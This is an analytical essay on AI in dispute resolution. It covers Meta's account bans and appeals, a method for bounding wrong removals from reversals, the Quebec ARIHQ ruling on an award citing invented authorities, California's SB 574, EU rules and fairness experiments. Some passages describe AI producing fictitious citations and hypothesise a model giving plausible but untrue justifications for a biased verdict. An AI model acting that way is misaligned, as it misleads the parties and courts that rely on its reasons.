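Meta's rules were also hard to follow. A user may be barred from posting for 30 days after five strikes, according to one of its pages, or after ten strikes, according to another. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a permanent ban was a block on live broadcasts. Meta had imposed that block on this user ten times, although the threats were in ordinary posts. The Board suggested a temporary ban on posting instead, which seems much more likely to have an effect.

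More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said that they didn't understand why Meta had banned them, or that it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board wrote in its guidance that appeals are not effective "if they run the same decision through the same automated process". It wants users to be able to explain their appeals in writing, and humans to have priority in borderline cases. This matters most when a single violation leads to a permanent ban, because users can then lose their whole account over one error.

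These are guiding principles for the industry, not formal recommendations to Meta, because the case was a pilot. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) reported in July that Meta had promised a response in two months. In March, before the decision, Turner wrote for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) that the Board's review would bring greater transparency to account decisions.

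McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, credits Meta for its AI support assistant, which helps users understand why Meta removed their content and track their appeals. That credit seems fair, because a chatbot that can explain a decision at any hour is useful, provided it isn't the only thing the user can reach. McConnell also notes that the Board does not yet have a mandate to take account appeals from users.

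On December 2, 2026, the Oversight Board announced another account case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The Instagram account had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, but no posts. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer decided that the picture broke Meta's rules. Meta argues that a picture is stronger evidence of an account's purpose when it is the profile picture than when it appears in a single post. The case should help clarify when a profile alone justifies a ban.

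It probably won't help much with the complaints about automated appeals. Meta referred both cases to the Board, and people at Meta made or reviewed both bans. The account holder gave the Board no statement in the June case, and the user in the December case never appealed to Meta. A better test would be a ban like Rodney's, where the user appealed with new evidence and lost.

### What reversals prove

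Agarwal and colleagues found a way to use appeals to set a minimum on the number of wrong removals, without knowing who appeals or why. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence and under the same rule, it concedes that the removal was wrong. There must therefore be at least as many wrong removals as there are reversals of this kind.

Some reversals aren't real concessions. The platform may have restored a post out of goodwill, changed its policy or made a mistake on appeal. If e is the share of such reversals, then:

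F ≥ (1 − e)R

Now suppose the platform has promised that no more than a share b of its D removals will be wrong, which the paper calls its error budget. The platform has broken its promise if:

(1 − e)R / D > b

In the paper's example, a platform removes one million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has an error budget of 3 percent, or 30,000 posts. If every reversal was a real concession, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong. The conclusion holds until e reaches 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2 percent:

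| Reversals that weren't real errors (e) | Minimum wrong removals | Share of all removals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47,000 | 4.7% | Target missed |
| 20% | 37,600 | 3.8% | Target missed |
| 36.2% | About 30,000 | 3.0% | Break-even |
| 50% | 23,500 | 2.4% | Nothing proved |

Users who stay silent can only add to the number of wrong removals, so it doesn't matter here that people who complain aren't typical, which is the usual objection to complaint data. The platform also doesn't need to wait for every appeal, because if all the reversals are genuine, the total passes 30,000 when about 64 percent of them have arrived.

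The argument does depend on several assumptions:

- Every reversal belongs to one of the D removals. If a platform counts the removals it made in March and the reversals it made in March, some of those reversals will belong to February's removals, and the comparison fails.
- No removal counts twice.
- The second reviewer had the same evidence and context, and applied the same version of the policy just as strictly.
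- Apart from the share e, each reversal identifies a real error under that policy.
- The platform set its target in advance, for this particular group of removals.

Many of the best appeals succeed because the user adds new evidence, and under the same-evidence requirement, granting them doesn't count as conceding an error. For example, if hackers had posted forbidden material on Rodney's accounts, removing it was correct on the evidence the system had, even if her accounts were later restored. For hacked accounts, e could easily exceed 36 percent. Agarwal and colleagues think the break-even value will usually leave enough room for a platform to act without measuring e, but their paper is purely theoretical and has no data on this. Its example isn't based on Meta's records.

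"Wrong" also means wrong under the platform's own policy. If the marketplace permanently bans users for any use of the word "crook", and the model applies that rule faithfully, its decisions contain no errors, however unfair the rule is.

### Why few appeals don't prove quality

If the platform had reversed 10,000 removals instead of 47,000, and all the reversals were genuine, at least 1 percent of its removals would have been wrong, but the true figure could be 1 percent or 20 percent. A platform can also lower the count by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore insist on reporting a low count as "no contradiction detected" and not as a clean result.

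The test can't detect a problem if too few removals can be appealed. If users could appeal only 20,000 of the million removals, at most 20,000 could be reversed, and the platform would stay within its 3 percent budget on this test however badly it performed. The test also gives less protection to groups of users who seldom appeal.

Comparing reversals with a platform's own audit, in which experts recheck a random sample of removals, can show that the audit underestimates errors, but it doesn't measure the quality of moderation. Suppose the audit estimates that at most 60,000 removals were wrong. If 70,000 removals were correctly reversed on appeal, that estimate must be too low. But if moderation got twice as bad and the audit tracked the change correctly, its upper limit would rise to about 120,000 and the comparison would not reveal the decline. And if the model, the appeal reviewers and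 the auditors all misapply the policy in the same way, there will be too few reversals and the audit will underestimate the number of wrong removals.

The same reasoning applies to people who report content. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and later concedes, after reports, that it wrongly left up another 140,000. Even if every removal was correct, the platform caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7 percent, so it missed a target of 95 percent. This calculation is more fragile, because it holds only if the million includes every violating post that any of the platform's systems removed.

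European law doesn't yet supply what these tests need. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the number of complaints and reversals, along with indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, but it doesn't define accuracy or require a target. A platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions that nobody overturned, then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. Nobody can use the Commission's total of nearly 50 million reversals to test a particular platform, because it combines different platforms and rules.

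Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare an error budget in advance for each group of decisions. They acknowledge the objection that a platform would set its budget too high to ever exceed. To prevent this, they would require the declared budget to match the target the company uses internally, and require the company to publish a reason for any change. The proposal is sensible, and more striking because it comes from Meta employees, though the paper doesn't commit Meta to adopting it.

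Even with a declared target, appeals would reveal nothing about good decisions and very little about mistakes that users accept without appealing. To learn about those, a platform has to check removals that nobody appealed. It could send a random sample of them to a certified outside body, with the evidence attached and the original verdict hidden.

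## Whether the law requires a human decider

An appeal brings a person in after a model has decided. Some laws go further and require a person to make the original decision. That requirement matters most in arbitration, where a fault in the process is one of the few grounds for overturning an award.

### The rule against delegation

Under the rule against delegation, anyone with a power to decide must normally exercise it personally. If the roofer and the contractor choose an arbitrator who spent thirty years on building sites, they have agreed to accept that person's judgment, and the arbitrator can't hand the case to a colleague neither of them chose. Under a related maxim, whoever decides a case must also hear it. Otherwise the roofer could argue before one person and have the case decided by another who never heard the argument.

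In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court applied this rule to AI. Judge Martin Sheehan gave four reasons for it: the parties choose their arbitrator, arbitrators must keep their deliberations confidential, the public has to trust the process, and writing reasons improves a decision. On the last point, Sheehan quoted an earlier Quebec ruling's observation that judges often don't discover that a first impression was wrong until they try to justify it.

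The rule doesn't forbid help. An arbitrator may use research assistants, clerks and translators, or consult colleagues, but must remain responsible for the reasons.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults on behalf of a public health authority in Montreal. It said the authority owed it about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had beds available but no residents yet. The authority refused to pay in August 2021 and again that November.

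A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents such facilities, gives a facility 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ filed one on August 1, 2024, almost three years after the refusal. The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim on August 8, 2025, because the notice was late, and did not decide whether the authority owed Osman the money.

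ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to set the award aside on two grounds. The first was public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. Sheehan rejected this argument. A Quebec court can't overturn an award for a legal mistake, even one about a public-policy rule, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. This result didn't, because the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause requiring a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

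The second ground, that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure, succeeded. The arbitrator's own legal analysis relied on one article, three court decisions and one arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The court decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal publisher confirmed that the arbitral award didn't exist.

The health authority objected that no expert had shown that AI was involved. Sheehan answered that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities. Since every legal authority supporting the reasoning was fictitious, the court concluded that the arbitrator had delegated the power to decide and had failed to check the result. It set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The new arbitrator may also dismiss the claim.

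The weakest step in the judgment is inferring from the invented cases that the arbitrator delegated the decision. An arbitrator could decide alone that the notice was late and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be careless, but the arbitrator would still have made the decision. Sheehan seems to answer that finding and writing the reasons is part of deciding, and that an arbitrator who had looked up the cases might have thought again.

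The award treated the 90-day limit as a "forfeiture" clause that parties can create by contract, and it cited the fictitious cases in support. But Sheehan found that under Quebec law only legislation can create a forfeiture. The arbitrator could still have reached the same result by treating the clause as a notice requirement, like the 120-day clause in the real case, so a proper search might have changed the reasoning but not the winner.

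Sheehan did not condemn all use of AI. An award with a wrong reference, or one that an arbitrator drafted with some help from AI, may stand if the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings and how far it affected the award. The judgment leaves open whether a court with wider powers, such as one hearing an ordinary appeal, could uphold a correct decision despite the breach.

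Some of the judgment's general criticisms of AI are less convincing. It says computer programs follow a fixed logic to a predetermined result, which is a poor description of language models. But the rule against delegation doesn't depend on how AI works, since it would also stop an arbitrator from handing the case to a brilliant colleague.

### Would an accurate AI-drafted award survive?

Suppose the roofer's arbitrator, in an ordinary arbitration, pastes both sides' submissions into a chatbot and asks it who should win. The arbitrator checks every citation, finds no mistakes and signs the chatbot's draft.

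Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* suggests that such an award would stand, because using AI in drafting wouldn't by itself justify setting it aside if the arbitrator had verified the authorities. That is probably right in practice, but the judgment is stricter in principle. Under the judgment, the chosen arbitrator should draft the decision, and checking citations doesn't amount to working out who should win. The roofer could argue that the arbitrator broke this rule, but it would be much harder to show that the breach affected the outcome, and that effect is what persuaded the Quebec court.

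The post also notes that the Quebec provision closely mirrors one in the UNCITRAL Model Law and another in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. Courts elsewhere could therefore borrow the reasoning, although they don't have to follow a Quebec trial court.

The roofer would also have to find out that the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360 asked how anyone could detect this without glaring signs such as invented cases. The arbitrator's deliberations are confidential, and any chat with the model is private. As models invent fewer cases, the losing party will have less evidence to find.

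### LaPaglia v. Valve

LaPaglia v. Valve, the US lawsuit mentioned earlier, shows how hard the proof can be. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games on Valve's online store Steam, claimed that Valve's market power had inflated the prices he paid. He sought about $3,267 in damages and other relief. An arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association heard his claims together with those of 22 other people and rejected them all in January 2025.

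In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), asked a federal court to overturn the award on three grounds, one of which was that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. Morrow wrote that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club, and had wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The 29-page award came 15 days after the final brief, in a case with a 2,000-page transcript. It also contained statements about the games industry that, according to Morrow, were not in the record. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether AI had written one of these passages, and ChatGPT said it was likely.

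The statements from outside the record are the strongest evidence here, but an arbitrator could also have got them from memory or a web search. ChatGPT's guess is very weak evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) also reports that Valve, in reply, said the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that doesn't contain it. The blog traced the words to what appears to be an annotation printed with the case.

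The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case on December 9, 2025, without considering this evidence. The court explained in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such petitions. LaPaglia needed another basis, such as a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. The arbitrator had awarded him nothing, and since a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, courts deciding whether they have jurisdiction look only at the petition, not the underlying claims. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

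LaPaglia might have lost even if the court had reached the AI claim. The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court overturn an award for corruption or fraud, evident bias, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or arbitrators exceeding their powers. Some courts also accept "manifest disregard of the law" as a ground. In January 2026, the Supreme Court declined to settle whether this ground exists, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). A Bracewell lawyer describes the doctrine as aimed at arbitrators who deliberately ignore law they know applies. That description doesn't cover an arbitrator who believes an invented case is real.

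The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a hallucinated citation alone probably wouldn't be enough. An American court reviewing the ARIHQ award could therefore reach the opposite result. The losing side's best argument would be LaPaglia's, that an arbitrator who delegates the decision exceeds the powers the parties granted.

### When both parties choose the AI

The ground that succeeded in Quebec was that the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties agreed on. If the roofer and the contractor have accepted the American Arbitration Association's rules for its AI arbitrator, an AI-written preliminary decision is part of the agreed procedure. The ARIHQ reasoning would then mostly support the award, if the human arbitrator reviewed the preliminary decision as the rules require.

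An award with no human behind it has a weaker legal basis. Amy Schmitz, another law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, notes that the US statute requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which favours whatever the parties chose. But she considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award. The parties also can't waive the public's interest in trusting arbitration, which is one of Sheehan's four reasons. Some countries settle the matter by statute. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to serve as arbitrator in domestic arbitration.

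California has written the delegation rule into its arbitration law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the text. An arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. There is no exception for parties who consent. The text gives no start date for these rules, so they should apply from January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California laws.

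The law firm Reed Smith concluded in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) that an earlier draft of the bill would have kept the association's AI arbitrator out of California-based arbitrations. The final wording may well do the same, since a preliminary decision on who should win is hard to separate from the decision-making process. The association could answer that its arbitrators delegate nothing, because the parties assigned the preliminary decision to the AI.

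It could also argue that federal law overrides the ban. Horton warned before the bill passed that a categorical ban could conflict with Supreme Court rulings that protect the "fundamental attributes of arbitration" from state interference. The section on arbitrators doesn't specify what happens to an award that breaks the rule, so courts will have to decide.

California was less strict with employers. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes another law signed the same day, which forbids employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. Employers can therefore use a model to help decide whether to dismiss a worker, but an arbitrator who hears the resulting dispute may not delegate any part of the decision to a model.

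### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk list includes systems that help judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case, and those used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", as quoted by the law firm Aceris Law. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, limits the second group to systems used in proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

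An arbitral award has such effects, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* concludes from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 that arbitration is covered. The Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the law and drafts a judgment. The example concerns courts, but it also fits the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. A marketplace's decision about the lamp is a harder case, because the marketplace would probably say that it is applying its own guarantee, which isn't dispute resolution in the Act's sense.

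Article 6 of the Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk because they perform only a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from past decision patterns without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. Software that sorts exhibits by date or corrects the grammar of a finished award should qualify. A summary that the arbitrator reads in place of the file is much more doubtful. The system's provider assesses whether the exemption applies, under a procedure described in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

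The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must keep automatic logs. The organisation using it must keep those logs for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise the system. None of these duties expressly requires a person to decide the case. Under Recital 61, final decisions should remain human, but a recital guides the reading of a law and doesn't create a duty by itself.

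These obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, changed the timetable. The new date for systems on this list is December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The logs may be the most useful part for losing parties. In Quebec, a party has three months to challenge an award, so logs kept for six months would still exist when a similar dispute reached court. They might show whether the arbitrator changed the draft. But the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and an arbitrator who secretly uses a general chatbot may leave no such record.

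The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article protects individuals, so the lamp's buyer could invoke it but the roofing company couldn't. Whether losing 200 dollars is significant enough is debatable, but the suspension of an account that someone needs to earn a living is much more likely to qualify.

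Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A marketplace that relies on one of these two exceptions can let a model decide first, as long as a human can intervene afterwards. The Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to complaints about content.

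Adding a person at the end of the process doesn't necessarily exempt a company from Article 22. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a model's recommendation on a refund could count as the decision if employees almost always follow it.

### Guidance from India and the arbitral institutions

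India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for AI in courts on June 3, 2026. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, the draft's 57 provisions make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold only the human decision-maker accountable. On July 2, the court criticised two company-law tribunals for treating material invented by AI as precedent, and said AI may only aid adjudication. The draft doesn't cover arbitration and has little on how lawyers use AI, though lawyers are often the source of invented cases.

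Arbitral institutions mostly rely on guidance, which binds an arbitrator only if the parties or the tribunal adopt it. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines forbid arbitrators from delegating their decision-making to AI, and California's new section follows them closely. The American Arbitration Association's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators offers a template order that lets the parties and the tribunal agree on permitted uses at the start.

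Timetables and lists of undisputed facts are easy cases for these rules, but summaries are more contested. In a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, 66 percent of respondents supported using AI to summarise submissions, while 77 percent were comfortable with AI-assisted calculations of damages, costs and interest. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) identifies a harder case, in which the arbitrator asks for the model's opinion on a question the tribunal has to decide. Asking after reaching a tentative view is much like consulting a colleague, but an arbitrator who asks first may simply adopt the answer.

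### Ban, consent or review

Lawmakers can forbid arbitrators to delegate, allow it if both parties consent, or allow it if a person properly reviews the result. The table applies each rule, in its simplest form, to four awards:

| Award | Ban on delegation | Consent required | Human review required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIHQ: invented authorities, no agreement to use AI | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
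| AI secretly decides and drafts; arbitrator checks it all | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Both parties choose an AI that decides alone | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Association's AI arbitrator, with careful review | Probably invalid | Valid | Valid |

ARIHQ comes out the same way under all three rules, so it gives little help in choosing between them.

A ban is the easiest rule to state and protects parties who want a person's judgment. Its main problem is that it mostly restricts those who are open about using AI. California could stop the association from offering a system with published rules, while an arbitrator who secretly pastes the file into a chatbot would probably never be caught. A ban also prevents two companies from choosing a cheap AI decision on a small debt.

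Consent works well if both sides understand what they are accepting and can refuse. The roofer and the contractor can do both, because the association asks for their agreement in each case. Consumers are in a different position. Steam's subscriber agreement promised customers "a neutral arbitrator". If a company replaced those words with "an AI system", most customers would click "accept" without noticing.

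Human review protects people who never had a real choice, but a signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the decision. The ARIHQ arbitrator issued the award in the usual way, even though it cited five fictitious authorities. A law that requires review should therefore also require evidence of it, such as a log of what the arbitrator opened and changed.

For arbitration, the best rule is probably to require both consent and review. The parties would agree to the use of AI after the dispute arises, and the arbitrator would disclose what the AI did and what the arbitrator checked. That would be too expensive for a dispute over a 200-dollar lamp. For small claims like that, the GDPR's approach seems more realistic. The model may decide first, and either party can then ask for a person who has the power to change the result.

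## Why a losing party should accept the verdict

The law can make a losing party comply with a verdict, but the loser may still see no good reason to accept it. Accepting a verdict here means complying with it and ending the quarrel, whether or not the loser believes it is right. A seller who remembers wrapping a lamp carefully can pay the refund and still think the decision was wrong.

Psychologists can test whether people accept a model's verdicts, but whether people have good reason to accept them depends on the procedure. People might accept verdicts from a biased procedure because the explanation is polite, or reject verdicts from a good one because they distrust computers.

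### What makes a procedure feel fair

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker published *Procedural Justice* in 1975. They argued that parties care about how someone reaches a decision as well as who wins, and that they want to present their case because it may influence the result. Tom Tyler and other psychologists later found that people value the chance to speak even when it has little influence, because it shows that their views count. Tyler's work emphasises four features of a fair procedure:

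- Voice: the parties can tell their side to someone who considers it.
- Neutrality: the decider applies the same rules to everyone and favours neither side.
- Respect: the decider treats the parties politely and takes their rights seriously.
- Trustworthy motives: the parties believe that the decider is trying to do the right thing.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) summarises evidence that litigants who regard a procedure as fair are more likely to accept its result. People need both to speak and to feel that someone has heard them.

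The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator offers a form of voice by summarising a party's submission and then asking, "Did I get it right?" In the association's account, Bridget McCormack connects this step to research on feeling heard.

It is harder to show the losing party that the motives behind a verdict are trustworthy. A model has no stake in the lamp refund, but the seller can reasonably ask why the marketplace chose that model and who wrote its instructions.

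### The decider, the hearing and the reasoning

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 Americans to read about John Smith, who lost a legal decision. In one version, John bought a $2,500 camera and found a smudge on the lens. The retailer refused a refund, and John lost the arbitration. In the others, John was refused bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John could speak at a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning step by step. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 people. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating:

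| Feature | Three cases (2020) | Bail only (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the bail experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning raised fairness ratings about as much for the algorithm as for the human. Together they added about 0.58 points, the same size as the penalty for using an algorithm, so participants rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human with neither. A human who offers both is still rated fairer than an algorithm that does, but a hurried employee who answers refund claims with a template offers neither.

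The researchers also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Beliefs about its accuracy explained 29 percent of the gap, and beliefs about whether it considered all the relevant facts explained 27 percent. Beliefs about whether John had a good opportunity to speak explained only 2 percent. These estimates depend on an assumption the researchers couldn't test, but they suggest that some of the resistance would fade if people came to see models as more accurate.

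The type of case made a bigger difference than the type of decider. A human arbitrator who refused the camera refund scored 3.6 on average, while an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence scored 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust public courts more than private arbitration. Readers may also have thought John deserved the refund, since he had seen the smudge. Either way, if a marketplace replaced its model with a person, many losing customers might still think the process unfair.

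These experiments are several years old. Their participants had nothing at stake, and the algorithm was described as a statistical system, not a language model. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on people who had just lost a real dispute to a language model.

### Reasons, even empty ones

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) isolated the effect of giving reasons. The study showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Each participant saw decisions by humans or by an automated system, with one of five levels of explanation. In the daycare case, the least specific explanation said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. The most specific ones told the mother applying for a place that the centres she had chosen were full, or that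 she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

The table shows how much each explanation raised the fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reasons:

| Explanation | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |
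| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

Specific reasons helped the automated system more, reducing its disadvantage from about half a point to about 0.2 points. A marketplace that tells the seller "you lost because you sent no evidence of how you packed the lamp" should therefore meet less resistance than one that only cites its guarantee.

But the reference to "applicable regulations" also raised the ratings, although it told people almost nothing. People may accept a decision more readily because it comes with something that looks like a reason. A company could use this to reduce complaints without making its decisions fairer, so a lack of complaints does not prove fairness.

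### Adding a person

Many institutions prefer an arrangement in which a person reviews the algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, covering sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding the person eliminated the fairness gap. According to a seminar notice of the same title from NJB, a Dutch law journal, some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, and even the brief review closed the gap.

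The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. This is a serious danger because a careless reviewer may catch almost none of a model's errors. A company also has little commercial reason to pay for an hour-long review if a quick click satisfies people just as well.

The review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because a human judge reassures only people who trust human judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a US study that fits this explanation, in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

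### Agreeing with the result

The 2022 experiments couldn't measure how much winning matters, because John lost in every version. A study of Facebook users comes closer to measuring this. The researchers showed people moderation decisions and attributed them at random to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. According to a summary by the research institute Stanford HAI, participants considered algorithms the most impartial but expert panels more legitimate, so neutrality, one of Tyler's four features, evidently doesn't determine legitimacy on its own.

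How legitimate participants found a decision depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it. They were judging other people's posts, and someone who had just lost an account would probably care even more about the result. Most losing parties are therefore unlikely to be satisfied, whoever decides.

The American Arbitration Association's announcement *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026) reports that, in a survey with the legal-research company Jus Mundi, arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trusted it significantly more than those who don't, although concerns remain. The association attributes the difference to experience, but people who already trusted AI were probably more likely to start using it. The association benefits from its interpretation because it sells AI arbitration. The survey covers people who work in arbitration, not people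 who have lost a case to an AI.

### Consent

The experiments show what makes people accept a verdict, but not why a losing party should. The most familiar argument for accepting it is consent. If the buyer and seller chose a decider before they knew who would win, the loser has a reason to accept the result, just as someone who agrees to a coin toss has a reason to pay if they lose. Arbitration relies heavily on this idea. According to legal scholars interviewed by Bloomberg Government, the US Supreme Court treats consent as one of arbitration's defining features, along with a written agreement and a neutral decider.

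The lamp's buyer and seller consented only in a weak sense. They accepted the marketplace's standard terms, probably without reading them, and couldn't have negotiated a different judge. They may not know which model the marketplace uses, though the choice can change who wins. In the 99 consumer disputes that Wolters Kluwer described, all from a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. A company that knew this could write the model that favours it into its contract.

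Whether customers would have agreed to the procedure if asked depends on how good it is. A defender could argue that they would have, because a cheap decision is better than an expensive one. That may be true, but the argument no longer rests on consent, so the customers' click on "accept" adds nothing to it.

The marketplace could do better by asking for consent after the dispute arises, naming the model and offering a person as the alternative, but some parties would refuse. Quinn Emanuel cited the need for both sides to agree as one reason the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator started slowly.

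### Accuracy

A losing party also has some reason to accept the verdict of a decider that is usually right. The seller may be certain the lamp was intact when it left, but doesn't know what happened on the way. Both parties have 200 dollars at stake, which makes them poor judges of their own case.

It is hard to show that the model is usually right when many disputes have no agreed right answer. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how users, an AI system and professional moderators judged the same uncivil comments on a US publisher's platform. The 863 users made 8,588 decisions and chose to publish about two thirds of the time. Their choices were closer to the AI system's than to the professionals'. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI system could hold a comment for review while the professionals had to publish or block it. Still, Barnoy's conclusion that the three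 apply different thresholds seems right, and none of them can be called accurate until someone chooses a threshold.

This objection applies less to questions of fact. A marketplace could stage disputes by shipping a hundred lamps, chipping some before packing and others after delivery, and having its staff play the buyers and sellers. It would then know the right answer in every case. Staged disputes would differ from real ones, and they couldn't show who should bear the loss when the evidence is unclear. But they would give the seller better evidence of the model's accuracy than being told that it agrees with the marketplace's own employees.

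A model that has done well in tests can still be wrong about a particular dispute, such as one over the sale of a lamp. Its average accuracy gives the seller a reason to comply with a losing verdict, but the seller would still have a good reason to appeal after finding a photograph that the model never received.

### Reasons

An explanation lets the losing party check the decision and perhaps come to agree with it. The American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future* argues that developers can make AI systems auditable and explainable in ways that humans can't be.

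But a written explanation may not show what produced the verdict. A model could favour the buyer because the buyer writes better English, then justify the verdict with a sensible paragraph about packing. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that someone could design an AI to seem fair, for example by giving soothing but untrue explanations. The German experiment suggests that this would work.

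Human judges have the same weakness, since they don't always know or admit why they favoured one side. The loser mainly needs an explanation that justifies the result, and can check it against the rule and the evidence without knowing how the judge, human or model, reached the verdict. If the guarantee requires sellers to prove safe delivery and the seller sent no proof, a verdict for the buyer is justified even if the buyer's writing style also influenced the model.

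This reply works for clear cases. In a close case, a good writer can justify either result, and the loser needs to know whether the stated reason determined the verdict. The marketplace can test this with a model. If the stated reason is that the seller had no packing photograph, staff can add a suitable one and rerun the case several times, because verdicts vary. If the seller still loses every time, the missing photograph probably wasn't decisive. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Chen and colleagues quote, notes that nobody can reliably test a human judge by presenting the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed.

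### Accountability

When a verdict is wrong, someone should have to explain it, correct it and, if necessary, bear the consequences. This accountability gives the decider a reason to be careful and the losing party a reason to trust that they were. A model has no job or career to lose, so the losing party lacks that assurance when a model decides. The American Arbitration Association's answer, quoted by Akin Gump, is that a human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision.

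Making one person responsible may misplace the blame. A reviewer with five minutes for each case could take the blame for an error they had little chance of catching, while the people who wrote the prompt would never have to explain the error to the losing party. The reviewer would then protect the company more than the parties.

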